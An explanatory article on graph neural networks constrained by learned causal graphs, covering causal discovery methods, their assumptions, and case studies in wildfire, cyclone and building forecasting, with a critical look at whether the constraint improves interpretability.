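# Graph neural networks constrained by a learned causal graph, and whether the constraint makes them easier to interpret

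## What it means to constrain a network with a learned causal graph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data that form a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. The nodes may be atoms in a molecule, weather stations, genes or regions of a brain. The network stores a list of numbers for each node, called the node's representation, and updates it using the representations of the node's neighbours. Often the edges are known in advance, as with chemical bonds or roads. In many other problems, researchers have only a record of how the measured quantities varied together, and must decide which ones count as neighbours.

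Some researchers estimate from the data which quantities cause which, and let the network pass information only along those edges. They hope this will give better predictions and a model that a person can interpret. In *Causal Graphical Models and Their Applications*, Sucar and Danks (2026) give the reason for the second hope, which is that an effect's causes explain it, regardless of what else correlates with it, and most neural networks learn only correlations. Whether a causal graph makes a network easier to interpret depends on separate facts about the world, the network and the person interpreting it, and it is easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

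### How a graph limits a computation

GNNs work by message passing, a scheme under which *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) brought together at least eight earlier models. In each round, every node collects messages from its neighbours, adds them up, and combines the total with its own representation. If each node holds a single number h, a very simple version of the rule is

hᵢ(new) = hᵢ(old) + ½ × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ hⱼ(old)

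Here A is the adjacency matrix, a table of numbers that shows which nodes are connected, in which direction and how strongly. In this example, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an arrow runs from node j to node i, and 0 if not. A working network uses learned weights instead of the ½ and applies a nonlinear function to the result.

In a graph with three nodes, rainfall, soil moisture and river level start at 4, 2 and 6. Arrows run from rain to soil, soil to river, and rain to river. After one round, the river node holds 6 + ½(4 + 2) = 9 and the soil node holds 2 + ½(4) = 4. The rain node has no incoming arrow, so it stays at 4. Deleting the arrow from rain to river changes one entry of A from 1 to 0.

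| Value at the river node | Rain = 4, all three arrows | Rain = 4, rain → river deleted | Rain = 8, rain → river deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After one round | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| After two rounds | 13 | 9 | 10 |

Without an arrow from rain to river, doubling the rain makes no difference to the river after one round. It does after two, because the extra rain reaches the river through the soil node. Jiang, Liu and Xiong (2023), in *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality*, state the general rule that a stack of k layers links each node to neighbours up to k steps away. A missing edge therefore rules out only a direct route, and in a two-layer network the missing arrow doesn't mean that the river forecast is independent of rain.

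### What the arrows of a causal graph mean

Each arrow in a causal graph represents a claim that one thing in the world directly causes another, whereas an adjacency matrix describes a computation. Most authors require a causal graph to be a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which means that no path along its arrows leads back to its start.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains causal graphs with a gas grill. Gas level equals gas connected (0 or 1) times the knob setting (0 to 3). Flame equals gas level times igniter (0 or 1). Meat cooked equals flame times meat on (0 or 1). An arrow runs from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. If the knob is at 3, the meat is coming out well done, and someone forces the flame to low from outside, the model represents this intervention by replacing the flame equation with Flame = 1. The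 meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changes travel only forwards along the arrows. An arrow from X to Y thus means that X is a direct cause of Y, so that forcing X to change would change Y with the other variables held at some setting. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If the model omitted the flame, gas level would be a direct cause of cooked meat.

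A structural causal model is a set of such equations in general form, one per variable: Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ). The parents are the direct causes of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ stands for everything else that affects it. Message passing looks similar because it also computes a node from its neighbours. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025) argue in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* that the two match precisely, but they match only in form. The function fᵢ describes what would happen to the river if someone drained the soil, while a GNN's update function is trained to reduce error and would have the same form with any graph in the matrix.

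The causal Markov condition links a causal graph to data. Under this condition, once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything except its own effects, direct or indirect. If rain affects the river only through soil moisture, then someone who knows the soil moisture learns nothing more about the river from the rain gauge. This is the best reason to think that a causal constraint need not reduce accuracy. Tomorrow's river level has no effects yet, so a forecaster who has measured all its direct causes can drop every other past measurement without losing accuracy. The same reasoning does not apply to diagnosis. A fever is an effect of an infection and an excellent sign of one, but a network restricted to the infection's causes cannot use it.

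### Learning the graph, and what the data leave open

Causal discovery is the estimation of a causal graph from data, under stated assumptions. Apart from the Markov condition, three assumptions matter most.

One assumption is that there are no hidden confounders, meaning unmeasured common causes of two or more measured variables. If a pressure system drives both wind and humidity and nobody recorded the pressure, a method that relies on this assumption may well draw an arrow between wind and humidity. In *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on discovery from time series, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) call the assumption entirely untestable and leave it to human experts to judge. Some methods do without it and mark a suspected hidden cause with a double-headed arrow, but they take much more computing and support weaker conclusions.

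Causal faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not coincidence. (The faithfulness of an explanation, discussed below, is a separate concept.) The assumption fails when two causal routes cancel. Suppose rain raises a river directly but also leads dam operators to hold back the same amount of water. Rain and river level then look unrelated. In linear systems exact cancellation has probability zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and some violations leave detectable traces. Near-cancellation is the practical problem, because with limited data a very weak dependence looks like none. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) simulated random nonlinear systems of six variables with about one neighbour each, and measured how often every dependence implied by the graph exceeded a minimum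 correlation. About half the systems passed when the minimum was 0.03, and a fifth passed when it was 0.1. The survey *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) describes the assumption as untestable in practice.

For time series, most methods also assume stationarity, meaning that the causal relations stay the same throughout the record. Anyone who fits a single graph to thirty years of climate data, for example, makes this assumption. The measurements may still drift. Butler and colleagues give the example of a random walk, whose variance grows without limit even though the same rule produces each step.

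Discovery methods fall into three broad families. Methods of the first kind use independence tests: they begin with every pair of variables connected and delete an edge whenever the two become independent given some of the others (PCMCI, from *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017), is a version for time series). Score-based methods search for the graph that best fits the data at the least cost in edges, and several recent ones add a penalty that vanishes only when the graph has no cycles, so that ordinary gradient training can do the searching. Granger-type methods draw an arrow from X to Y if the past of X improves the forecast of Y, given everything else known. As an inequality, with Z for the other series:

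Var(next Y | past of X, Y and Z) < Var(next Y | past of Y and Z)

Granger causality is based on whether one variable helps predict another, and an effect can help predict its cause. Butler and colleagues show this with a pair of equations in which X influences Y but Y does not influence X. Because X can be calculated from two successive values of Y, a Granger test would produce a false arrow from Y to X.

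Other methods also have difficulty determining the direction of arrows. Suppose X, Y and Z are all correlated, but X and Z become independent once Y is known. Three graphs predict exactly that pattern: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z, and X ← Y → Z. Independence tests can't tell them apart, however much observational data is available. They can distinguish the collider X → Y ← Z, because X and Z start out independent and become dependent once Y is known. The PC algorithm, an early method based on independence tests, first finds the colliders, then uses them to orient what other edges it can, and leaves the rest without arrowheads. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains the algorithm step by step.

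Further assumptions can determine the missing edge directions. Assuming linear equations works only if the noise is non-Gaussian. Time order also works if there are no hidden confounders and measurements are frequent enough. If rain reaches the river in two hours but the gauge reports once a day, cause and effect fall in the same row of the table, so the data don't show which came first. A GNN that sends messages one way along each edge needs a direction for every edge, so any direction the data leave open must come from an assumption.

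### Where the graph enters the predictor

Causal structure can enter a predictor in at least five places, and they differ in how strictly they bind it.

- Discovery can run first and supply a fixed adjacency matrix. Job, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Causal Learning through Graph Neural Networks*, describe a system for recognising emotions from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Each node is one channel of the recording, and Granger causality between the channels fills the matrix.
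- A mask can delete connections inside an ordinary neural network, or a penalty can make them costly. Masking a single layer is not enough, because a hidden unit further on may mix what the mask kept apart. *Estimation-Prediction Tradeoff in Causal Probabilistic Temporal Graphs* (2026) states the full requirement: the masks of successive layers, composed, must reproduce the causal adjacency matrix exactly. A penalty shrinks the unwanted weights and may leave them above zero. *Use What You Know* (2026) goes softer still, and tilts the model's attention towards causal ancestors, so that an incomplete graph does limited damage.
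- The entries of the matrix can be trainable numbers, which the designer fits jointly with the forecaster. Training then favours edges that reduce forecast error, causal or not, unless something else in the objective pulls the other way.
- Where the input is already a graph, such as a molecule, one part of the model can select the piece that supposedly causes the label and pass only that piece to the predictor.
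- The graph can connect hidden variables that the model infers from raw data. Jiang and colleagues mention images of a pendulum, a light source and a shadow: the pixels are what the camera records, and the causal relations hold among the three objects.

### The case for interpretability, in three premises

Jiang and colleagues count poor explainability among the troubles that causal learning can ease. Mesinovic and colleagues share the hope, but also warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal vocabulary without the evidence to back it, and want causally inspired designs kept apart from causally validated findings. Spelled out, the claim that a causal graph makes a network interpretable rests on three premises:

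1. The learned graph is true of the world.
2. The network uses only what the graph allows.
3. A reader can use the graph to understand or predict the network.

If all three conditions hold, someone who studies the graph learns which inputs the network relies on and that those inputs are real causes. Each condition can fail while the others hold. A one-layer GNN given a random graph will follow it perfectly, even though the graph is false. A correct graph can also be shown beside a network that gets half its information from elsewhere. A reader who only wants to know what the network does can use a false graph, as long as the network follows it. The graph needs to be true when the reader wants to use the network to draw conclusions about the world, which is the use that distinguishes a causal graph from any other sparse diagram.

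Structural accuracy measures how well the learned graph matches the true one, where the true one is known. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of learned arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that the method found. Structural Hamming distance counts the arrows one would have to add or remove to turn the learned graph into the true one, and it weights every mistake equally. Structural intervention distance counts the pairs of variables for which the learned graph leads to a wrong prediction of how intervening on one would affect the other. This is closer to what someone planning to act on the graph needs to know.

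A learned graph that nobody has checked deserves a good deal of doubt, because discovery methods often make mistakes when tested against known graphs. Known graphs mostly come from simulation. Olko and colleagues ran four neural discovery methods on identical simulated data, and average F1 was between 0.60 and 0.85 for graphs of five variables and between 0.52 and 0.61 for graphs of ten. To find out whether poor searching was to blame, they scored every possible graph for 90 five-variable datasets, training separate networks for each variable and each possible set of parents. This recovered 34 of the 90 structures with 2,500 samples and 35 with 8,000, ignoring arrows whose direction the data cannot determine. These data had no time order, which would have helped. But Butler and colleagues report that most time-series methods also do poorly on CausalRivers, a benchmark of measured river data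 with verified causal links.

Checking that the network uses only what the graph allows requires a test of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names what the model's prediction depends on. With a hard mask, reading the architecture answers part of the question, but the rest requires experiments on the network. A sufficiency test keeps only the part of the input that the explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same, while a necessity test alters that part and checks whether the prediction changes. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) takes the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so that an explanation which fails badly on either scores near zero, and proves that one popular kind of minimal explanation can score exactly zero. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) defines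 an unfaithfulness score, 1 − exp(−D), where D measures the difference between the prediction from the explanation alone and the prediction from the full input. The score is 0 when the two predictions agree and approaches 1 as D grows.

Even a network that follows the graph exactly may not use every connection the graph allows. For example, the matrix may contain an arrow from wind to fire, but training may have driven that arrow's weight almost to zero. The graph limits which inputs the network can use, but the reasons for a particular forecast have to be found another way.

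To test directly whether people can use the graph, researchers can show it to one group and withhold it from another, then ask both groups what the network will predict if the rainfall doubles, or where the network's fault lies. Even before such an experiment, there is reason for caution, because a graph records which variables depend on which but not the form of the dependence. For example, the arrows in the gas grill graph don't show whether turning the knob up makes the flame higher or lower.

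Many papers offer other evidence, most often plausibility, which is agreement between an explanation and what experts already believe. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) separates plausibility from faithfulness. Its model produces contributions that add up exactly to the model's score, which ensures faithfulness. The paper separately measures how well explanations pick out a pattern that annotators have marked as the right answer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Integrated Gradients, a standard method for explaining a finished network, scored 0.88 on one synthetic dataset and 0.22 on another. The low score might mean that the method misdescribed the network, or that the network solved the task using something other than the marked pattern, and a plausibility score cannot distinguish these. A high score can also be misleading. If a network predicts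 floods from a faulty sensor, an explanation that names rainfall will seem right to a hydrologist but misdescribe the network. Agreement with experts is also weak evidence for a causal graph in particular, since a table of correlations would link rain to rivers too.

A method is stable if retraining it on the same data gives the same graph or explanation. Instability is stronger evidence against a method's output than stability is in its favor. If two runs produce different graphs, at least one is wrong, but runs that agree may also be wrong, since a hidden confounder would bias them all in the same way. A method could even be stable without learning anything from the data, for example by linking the variables in alphabetical order.

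### What each comparison isolates

Most published evidence concerns prediction, which none of these tests measures. A paper typically reports that a GNN with a causal graph has a lower error than some alternative, and what that result shows depends on the alternative. Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) built a framework for such comparisons in *No Metric to Rule Them All*. They replace the graph in a dataset with an empty, complete or random one, retune the model on each version, and compare the spread of scores over repeated training runs. If the original graph does no better than its replacement, they take this as evidence that it adds no information for the task beyond the node features. This was worth checking because earlier studies had found that methods that ignore the graph can win on popular benchmarks, and that GNNs have trouble ignoring a graph that does not help.

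For a learned causal graph, five controls are worth having.

| Control | What changes | What a win for the causal graph would show |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation graph | Edges join the most strongly correlated variables, at similar density | The discovery method found better edges than plain association does |
| Full graph | Every node is a neighbour of every other | Leaving edges out helps |
| Random graph | As many edges, placed at random | These particular edges help, beyond the benefit of having few |
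| No graph | Each node keeps to its own data | Exchanging information between nodes helps |
| Unconstrained baseline | Another kind of network, with the same inputs and no graph imposed | The constraint costs no accuracy, and may add some |

A GNN on a full graph is easy to confuse with the unconstrained baseline, which can give every input its own weight. Each node in the GNN still has to pool messages from all its neighbours, often with the same weights for each, and the GNN may do badly for that reason alone.

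Suppose a GNN forecasts with an error of 10 on a learned causal graph and 12 on a full graph. If a random graph of equal density also gives an error of 10, the gain came from having fewer edges, and the discovery step contributed nothing to accuracy. If an unconstrained network has an error of 9, the constraint reduces accuracy, which may be acceptable if the constrained model is in fact readable. Even if the causal graph clearly beats a correlation graph, its edges may not be causal, because an edge from a good proxy for an unmeasured cause lowers the error just as an edge from a real cause does.

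## Forecasting wildfires with a causal graph found beforehand

The simplest way to give a GNN a causal graph is to estimate the graph, fix it, and then train the network. Zhao, Prapas and colleagues (2024) did this for fires in Europe in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Wildfire Danger Prediction*. They argue that models behind critical decisions should be "right for the right reasons", and hoped that a causal graph would tie the forecasts to the processes that drive fires.

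The network uses six variables to forecast whether a patch of land will burn. Three describe the local weather: temperature, precipitation and vapour pressure deficit, which measures how much more moisture the air could hold and is high when the air is dry. The other three are climate indices, which have a single value for the whole region at any one time. The North Atlantic Oscillation and the Arctic Oscillation track large patterns of air pressure, and the Niño 3.4 anomaly tracks the Pacific warming known as El Niño. The data come from SeasFire, a global dataset covering 21 years in eight-day steps.

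### How PCMCI finds the graph

Zhao and colleagues estimated the graph with PCMCI, a causal discovery method for time series. The review *Causality for Earth Science* (2024) outlines the method's two steps.

The algorithm first searches for the possible parents of each variable, starting with every variable at every past lag as a candidate. Zhao and colleagues used monthly data on seven variables (the six inputs and burned area) with lags of up to six months, so each variable had 42 candidates. The algorithm drops any candidate that is independent of the variable, then any that is independent of it given the strongest other candidate, then given the two strongest, and so on. For example, if El Niño affects summer fires only through the spring rain, the algorithm drops it as a candidate for fires once it takes the rain into account.

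The second step tests every possible link again with the momentary conditional independence test, the "MCI" in the name. For a link from X, τ months ago, to Y now, the method draws an arrow unless

X(t−τ) ⊥ Y(t) | other parents of Y(t), parents of X(t−τ)

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Including the parents of X is what distinguishes this test from an ordinary one. Climate series change slowly, so two unrelated series can drift together for months and look connected. Conditioning on X's own past removes most of that drift.

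Zhao and colleagues measured dependence with partial correlation, which means regressing X and Y on the conditioning variables and then correlating the residuals. This can miss nonlinear effects, and they stress that fires respond to thresholds. They kept links with a p-value below 0.05. Seven variables and six lags allow 294 links, so about 15 would pass by chance even if no variable had any effect.

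The researchers expected some spurious links to remain, so they also used expert knowledge to restrict which links were allowed. Climate indices come first in the causal order, local weather second and burned area last. This rules out an arrow from Mediterranean rainfall to El Niño, for instance. Part of the graph therefore comes from experts rather than from causal discovery. Using expert knowledge this way is common in Earth science. *Spatio-temporal Causal Learning for Streamflow Forecasting* (Wan, Shah and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses a graph of how the river flows to guide the learning of the causal structure.

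Another assumption, that no variable affects another within the same month, is harder to accept. Vapour pressure deficit is a function of temperature and humidity, so a hot day raises it immediately. A later variant, PCMCI+, allows links within a time step.

### From link strengths to a fire forecast

Each of the six input variables becomes a node. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a series one step at a time and keeps a running summary, condenses each variable's recent history into 256 numbers, which form the node's starting representation. The history covers 39 eight-day steps for the weather variables and ten months for the climate indices.

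The strength of each causal link becomes an entry in the adjacency matrix. The matrix does not record lags, so a link that takes one month to act is entered the same way as one that takes five. After two rounds of message passing, the network averages the representations of the six nodes, and a final linear layer turns the average into scores for "fire" and "no fire".

Zhao and colleagues included burned area as the seventh node during causal discovery, but they masked it and all its edges before training because the answer could otherwise leak into the inputs.

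### Accuracy in the Mediterranean and the boreal forest

The researchers trained the networks on data from 2003 to 2015 and tested them on data from 2018 and 2019. Fires made up only about 1.1% of the Mediterranean samples, so a network that always predicted "no fire" would be right almost 99% of the time. The main measure is therefore the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be fires, recall is the share of fires that set off an alarm, and the area summarises the trade-off between them over all alarm thresholds. The second measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fire gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-fire.

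| Model, forecasting eight days ahead | Precision-recall area (%) | ROC area (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.1 | 50.0 |
| LSTM, no graph | 32.9 | 91.9 |
| GRU, no graph | 34.6 | 91.6 |
| GNN, full graph | 29.1 | 90.8 |
| GNN, correlation graph | 30.5 | 92.1 |
| GNN, causal graph | 34.6 | 92.4 |

The model with the causal graph scored higher than the models with the other two graphs on area under the precision-recall curve, and it tied with the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM that used no graph. On this evidence, the constraint neither raised nor lowered accuracy relative to the best unconstrained baseline.

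Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain over the other graphs to the removal of spurious links, but it could equally come from having fewer links of any kind. In the full graph, every entry of the matrix is 1, so every node receives the same total, which mixes the six variables together. The correlation graph also has a value for every pair of variables, and the paper mentions no cut-off to remove weak links. Only a random-graph control could distinguish between the two explanations, and the study doesn't include one.

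The LSTM and the GRU, neither of which uses a causal graph, differ by 1.7 points, so the causal graph's 4.1-point lead over the correlation graph may well be real. But the scores are averages over three training runs, without error bars, which isn't enough to confirm it. On ROC area the lead is 0.3 points. Some information from the test years also leaked into the causal graph, because PCMCI ran on all the data from 2001 to 2019. The leak would have been easy to avoid, but its effect is probably slight, since a matrix of six variables can't hold much information about individual fires.

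In the boreal forest of northern Europe, fires made up 0.0737% of the samples, or about one in 1,360. Zhao and colleagues plot the results for 8, 16 and 64 days ahead without giving the numbers. The causal GNN did best at eight days and then declined along with the other models. They think its decline may be due to the fixed graph, which ignores lags. They take the eight-day result as a sign that causal knowledge makes the network robust when fires are rare, but one horizon in one region is limited evidence for that.

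### Why the graph does not limit the inputs

The graph determines how this network mixes its six inputs, but all six still reach the forecast because the last layer averages all the nodes. Take three nodes, El Niño, temperature and rain, with values 2, 4 and 6, and the simple update rule from the previous section, in which each node adds half of what its neighbours send. Raising El Niño from 2 to 8 raises the final average by 3 if there is an arrow from El Niño to temperature, and by 2 if there isn't. Rain has no arrows but still has a weight of one third in the average. A variable would drop out only if its node passed nothing on, even to itself, and slowly changing climate series nearly always have a link from their own past.

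The imposed causal order implies that El Niño affects fires only through the local weather. This doesn't constrain the network, because the El Niño node goes directly into the average. The masked edges, which led into burned area, were the only ones that represented causes of fire. The remaining edges show how the climate variables affect one another. A reader can learn something about the climate from them, if the graph is correct, but can't tell which variables a fire forecast depends on.

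A discovered graph can restrict the inputs if the designer uses it differently. In *Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting*, Ganesh S., Tam and colleagues (2025) ran a version of PCMCI's first step on Atlantic storms and gave their regression models only the predictors it kept, so the models could not use any variable it removed. On unseen storms, this selection had a higher median score than selection by correlation, selection by random forest or no selection, for forecasts up to three days ahead. The researchers also chose the strictness of the discovery step by how well the resulting models predicted, so good predictions aren't independent evidence that the chosen variables are causes. They warn against treating the output as truth.

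### What SHAP showed, and what it needs

Zhao and colleagues explained their model's predictions with SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which gives each player on a team a share of the winnings equal to what that player adds, averaged over every order in which the players could have joined.

Suppose a model's average prediction of fire danger is 10%. It predicts 20% given only today's temperature, 30% given only the dryness, and 60% given both. Temperature adds 10 points if it is included before dryness and 30 if it is included after, so its SHAP value is the average, 20. Dryness adds 20 points if included first and 40 if included second, so its value is 30. The two values sum to 50, the difference between the 60% prediction and the 10% average.

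Zhao and colleagues applied SHAP to the Mediterranean test samples in which a fire did occur. They report three findings:

- High temperatures raised the predicted danger.
- Drier air raised it while the vapour pressure deficit was below 0.7, and lowered it above that.
- The climate indices had more influence at long lags, and El Niño in particular mattered most six to ten months ahead.

The temperature result is plausible, but any good fire model should show it. The reversal for dryness is more surprising. Very dry places may have little left to burn, or SHAP may have divided the credit oddly between temperature and dryness, which are correlated. The paper tests neither explanation.

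The El Niño finding, which Zhao and colleagues stress as a "memory effect" of distant climate patterns, is their weakest. They say El Niño intensifies the danger, but they plot absolute values for the indices, which show the size of an influence and not its direction. El Niño also has only one value at a time for all of Europe, so two test years offer very few separate episodes to learn from, however many patches of land they contain. Finally, PCMCI searched lags of only up to six months, so nearly all of the six-to-ten-month range lies outside the causal graph, and anything the network learned there did not come from a discovered link.

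SHAP works on any model that returns a prediction when someone changes the inputs, with or without a causal graph, so Zhao and colleagues could have run it on the GRU just as easily. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the causal graph made the explanations any better. *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON* (2023) applies SHAP to an unconstrained network that represents convection in a climate model. SHAP revealed that the network relied on rain that convection itself produces. In a live simulation, that input would rarely appear until the network had already predicted convection. The researchers then trained new models without such inputs.

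SHAP values also describe how a model works, which may differ from how the world works. Ganesh S. and colleagues gave the same hurricane predictors to a linear regression and a neural network. Among the predictors that causal discovery had added, the regression relied on wind shear and the neural network mainly on moisture near the surface.

Climate model research includes the comparison missing from the wildfire study. In *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations*, Kühbacher, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues (2024) computed SHAP values for three kinds of network that predict heating and moistening at each height in the atmosphere. The unconstrained networks used temperatures in the stratosphere to predict heating far below, which makes little physical sense. Networks given only the causes found by a discovery algorithm did not, and they were about as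 accurate. This is good evidence that limiting the inputs can change what a network relies on, though the result is partly guaranteed, because a network can't use an input it never receives. The third kind used no causal discovery. It started with all the inputs, penalised large input weights during training, and then dropped the inputs whose weights had stayed small. It removed the same implausible links with about a third of the computation. The benefit seems to come from pruning the inputs well, and causal discovery is one way to do that.

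### A discovered graph checked against the true one

Nobody knows the true causal graph for European fires. A year before the wildfire study, Langbridge, O'Donncha and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Temporal Graph Convolutional Neural Networks (CTGCN)*, tried the same approach on a simulated heating and ventilation system with a known graph of 30 sensors and 50 causal links. They ran PCMCI+ separately on each day of a year, grouping the sensors into clusters to save time, and combined the daily results into one graph. They fixed this graph before training a GNN to forecast a room's temperature.

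Most of the links the method found were false. Without clustering, it found about 150, of which 14% to 17% were real. With clustering, it found about 25, of which 33% to 39% were real. Both results are better than chance, since about 6% of links drawn at random would be real. Langbridge and colleagues point out that some of the false links are shortcuts past a sensor that the clustering had isolated, and so are not entirely wrong.

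The forecasts came out differently:

| Graph given to the network | Forecast error |
|---|---|
| True graph | 0.830 |
| Every sensor connected | 0.855 |
| No connections | 0.898 |
| Discovered graph (38% of links real) | 0.867 |
| The same graph, with links weighted by how often they appeared | 0.821 |

A graph in which roughly six in ten links were false gave better forecasts than the true graph. The last two rows have the same links, so the improvement between them comes entirely from the weights. Langbridge and colleagues suggest that the weights show which links matter most, whereas the true graph uses only ones and zeros. They did not test a weighted version of the true graph. Of the eight discovered versions they tested, four beat the fully connected graph and two beat the true one.

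On real traffic data from 228 points on Californian highways, the best causal graph cut the error by 39% compared with a graph of the distances between sensors. That test did not include a random or fully connected graph. The abstract promises "greater explainability", but the conclusion lists evaluating explainability as future work.

Hidden confounders are another reason why a false graph can forecast well. Braun, Fischbach and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Local States*, give a minimal example, in which a hidden process H affects X after one step and Y after two:

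X(t) = H(t−1) + noise, Y(t) = H(t−2) + noise

X has no effect on Y, but it helps to predict Y because today's X and tomorrow's Y both depend on the same value of H. If H and the noise all have variance 1, knowing X cuts the squared error of the forecast for Y by a quarter. A discovery method that handled hidden causes correctly would leave out the arrow from X to Y and lose that information. PCMCI, which assumes no hidden causes, would tend to draw the false arrow, which would improve the forecast.

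### A shuffled-graph control for tropical cyclones

In October 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues supplied the missing control in *Causal-prior-constrained deep learning for rapid-intensification warning*. They forecast whether the winds of a Pacific storm will strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day. They ran PCMCI+ on 522 storms from 2000 to 2017, well before their test years (2020 to 2024), and fixed the resulting 87 links in a GNN. Extra terms in the training objective push the network towards the link strengths and the direction of eight estimated effects.

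This graph restricts the inputs even less than the wildfire graph does. All 21 environmental variables also enter through a separate branch with no graph, and satellite images enter through a third branch. Li and colleagues call the graph an "auditable" prior. That is fair, since anyone can inspect the links used in training, but those links don't necessarily explain the forecast.

The full system averages five networks and has a Brier skill score of 0.259, where 0 is no better than always forecasting the long-run frequency and 1 is perfect. Removing both the graph branch and the extra training terms lowered the score by 0.032. The gain from including them was clear in 2020 and 2021 but not from 2022 onwards, as would be expected if the causal relations drift or if the graph reflected patterns specific to the period it was learned from.

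Li and colleagues then retrained each of the five networks with three shuffled graphs, in which every environmental variable kept its number of links but was linked to different variables. In the table, a positive number means that the network did better with the discovered graph, and an asterisk marks a difference that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Network (the paper's label) | Against no graph | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 | Shuffle 3 |
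|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part4 | −0.014 | −0.076 | −0.071 | −0.059 |
| LoRA-T5 | −0.026 | 0.015 | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| T2 | 0.032 | 0.001 | −0.004 | 0.068* |
| LoRA-sf | 0.080* | 0.010 | 0.062* | 0.055* |
| T5 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.020 | 0.002 |

The discovered graph was significantly better in three of the fifteen comparisons with a shuffled graph. The shuffled graph scored higher in six, but never significantly. The average difference across all comparisons was less than 0.001. The main text focuses on LoRA-sf, where the discovered graph does best, and according to the discussion, the controls link the gain to the discovered structure. That is true for LoRA-sf, but across the five networks together, the particular links seem to have made little difference.

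Li and colleagues also measured the share of attention each network gives to the graph branch when it combines its sources. This share is not a reliable measure of the graph's importance. Part4 gives the branch 69% of its attention, yet it scored slightly higher when trained without the branch. LoRA-sf benefits the most from the branch but gives it only 23%.

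## Building a learned causal graph into networks for tabular data

Some ordinary feed-forward networks for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a variable, use a learned causal graph in the same way as the wildfire network. They are not GNNs, because they have no nodes that exchange messages. Researchers estimate a graph over the columns and use it to restrict which variables may feed into the prediction of which others. The effect of this constraint is easier to see here because the networks are small and it acts on only a few layers of weights. Three such systems, CASTLE, CASTLE+ and CINN, form a single line of work from 2020 to 2026, and all depend on a causal discovery method named NOTEARS.

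### The NOTEARS penalty

PCMCI, which supplied the wildfire graph, removes links by testing for independence. NOTEARS, which Xun Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, instead looks for the graph whose equations fit the data best. In its basic form it models each variable as a weighted sum of the others, and keeps the weights in a matrix W, where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from i to j. Minimising the squared error alone would put arrows in both directions between correlated variables. The graph must have no loops, but the number of possible graphs is far too large to check them one by one. NOTEARS therefore measures "loopiness" with a smooth function that gradient training can push to zero:

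h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

Here d is the number of variables, W∘W is W with every entry squared, exp is the matrix exponential, and tr adds up the diagonal. If M stands for W∘W, the exponential is I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …, and the trace of Mᵏ adds up the products of the squared weights around every loop of k steps. The identity matrix I contributes d to the trace, so subtracting d leaves only the terms from loops. Squaring the weights keeps positive and negative loops from cancelling.

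With two variables, let a be the weight of the arrow from 1 to 2, and b the weight of the arrow back. M then has a² and b² off the diagonal and zeros on it, and its eigenvalues are ab and −ab. The trace of the exponential is the sum of the exponentials of the eigenvalues, so

h = e^(ab) + e^(−ab) − 2 = 2(cosh(ab) − 1)

This is zero only if ab = 0, so at least one of the two arrows must have zero weight. If a and b are both 1, h is about 1.09. If b falls to 0.1, h falls to 0.01, so a weak return arrow adds very little to h. Users of NOTEARS therefore pick a threshold and delete every arrow whose weight is below it.

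### CASTLE: discovering a graph as a side task

Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar (2020), in *CASTLE*, used this penalty to reduce overfitting. Their network has one sub-network for each variable, including the target, and each sub-network predicts its own variable from all the others. The sub-networks share the weights of their hidden layers but have separate input layers. The overall size of the weights leading from variable i into the sub-network for j serves as the strength of the arrow from i to j. Training minimises

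target error + λ × (error in reconstructing every variable + h² + β × size of the input weights)

The last term encourages sparsity by pushing input weights towards zero. Kyono and colleagues hope that the target's direct causes will make a compact set of predictors, and that learning to predict variables that share causes with the target will help train the shared layers.

However, if an effect of the target predicts it much better than its causes do, training will favour the effect. Kyono and colleagues accept that in such a case "the learned DAG may differ from the true DAG", since their aim is prediction. But in simulations where the inputs included causes of the target, CASTLE gave those causes larger weights than it gave the target's effects.

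On real data, CASTLE had a lower error than nine standard alternatives on every regression dataset in the paper, though on two of them the lead was only 0.001. The researchers also removed each part of the penalty in turn:

| Dataset (mean squared error) | Full CASTLE | No acyclicity term | No reconstruction term | No sparsity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 0.123 | 0.162 | 0.226 | 0.174 |
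| Wine Quality | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.753 | 0.713 |
| Facebook Metrics | 0.246 | 0.265 | 0.327 | 0.451 |
| Bioconcentration | 0.318 | 0.362 | 0.416 | 0.373 |
| Student Performance | 0.200 | 0.338 | 0.212 | 0.572 |
| Community Crime | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.334 | 0.478 |

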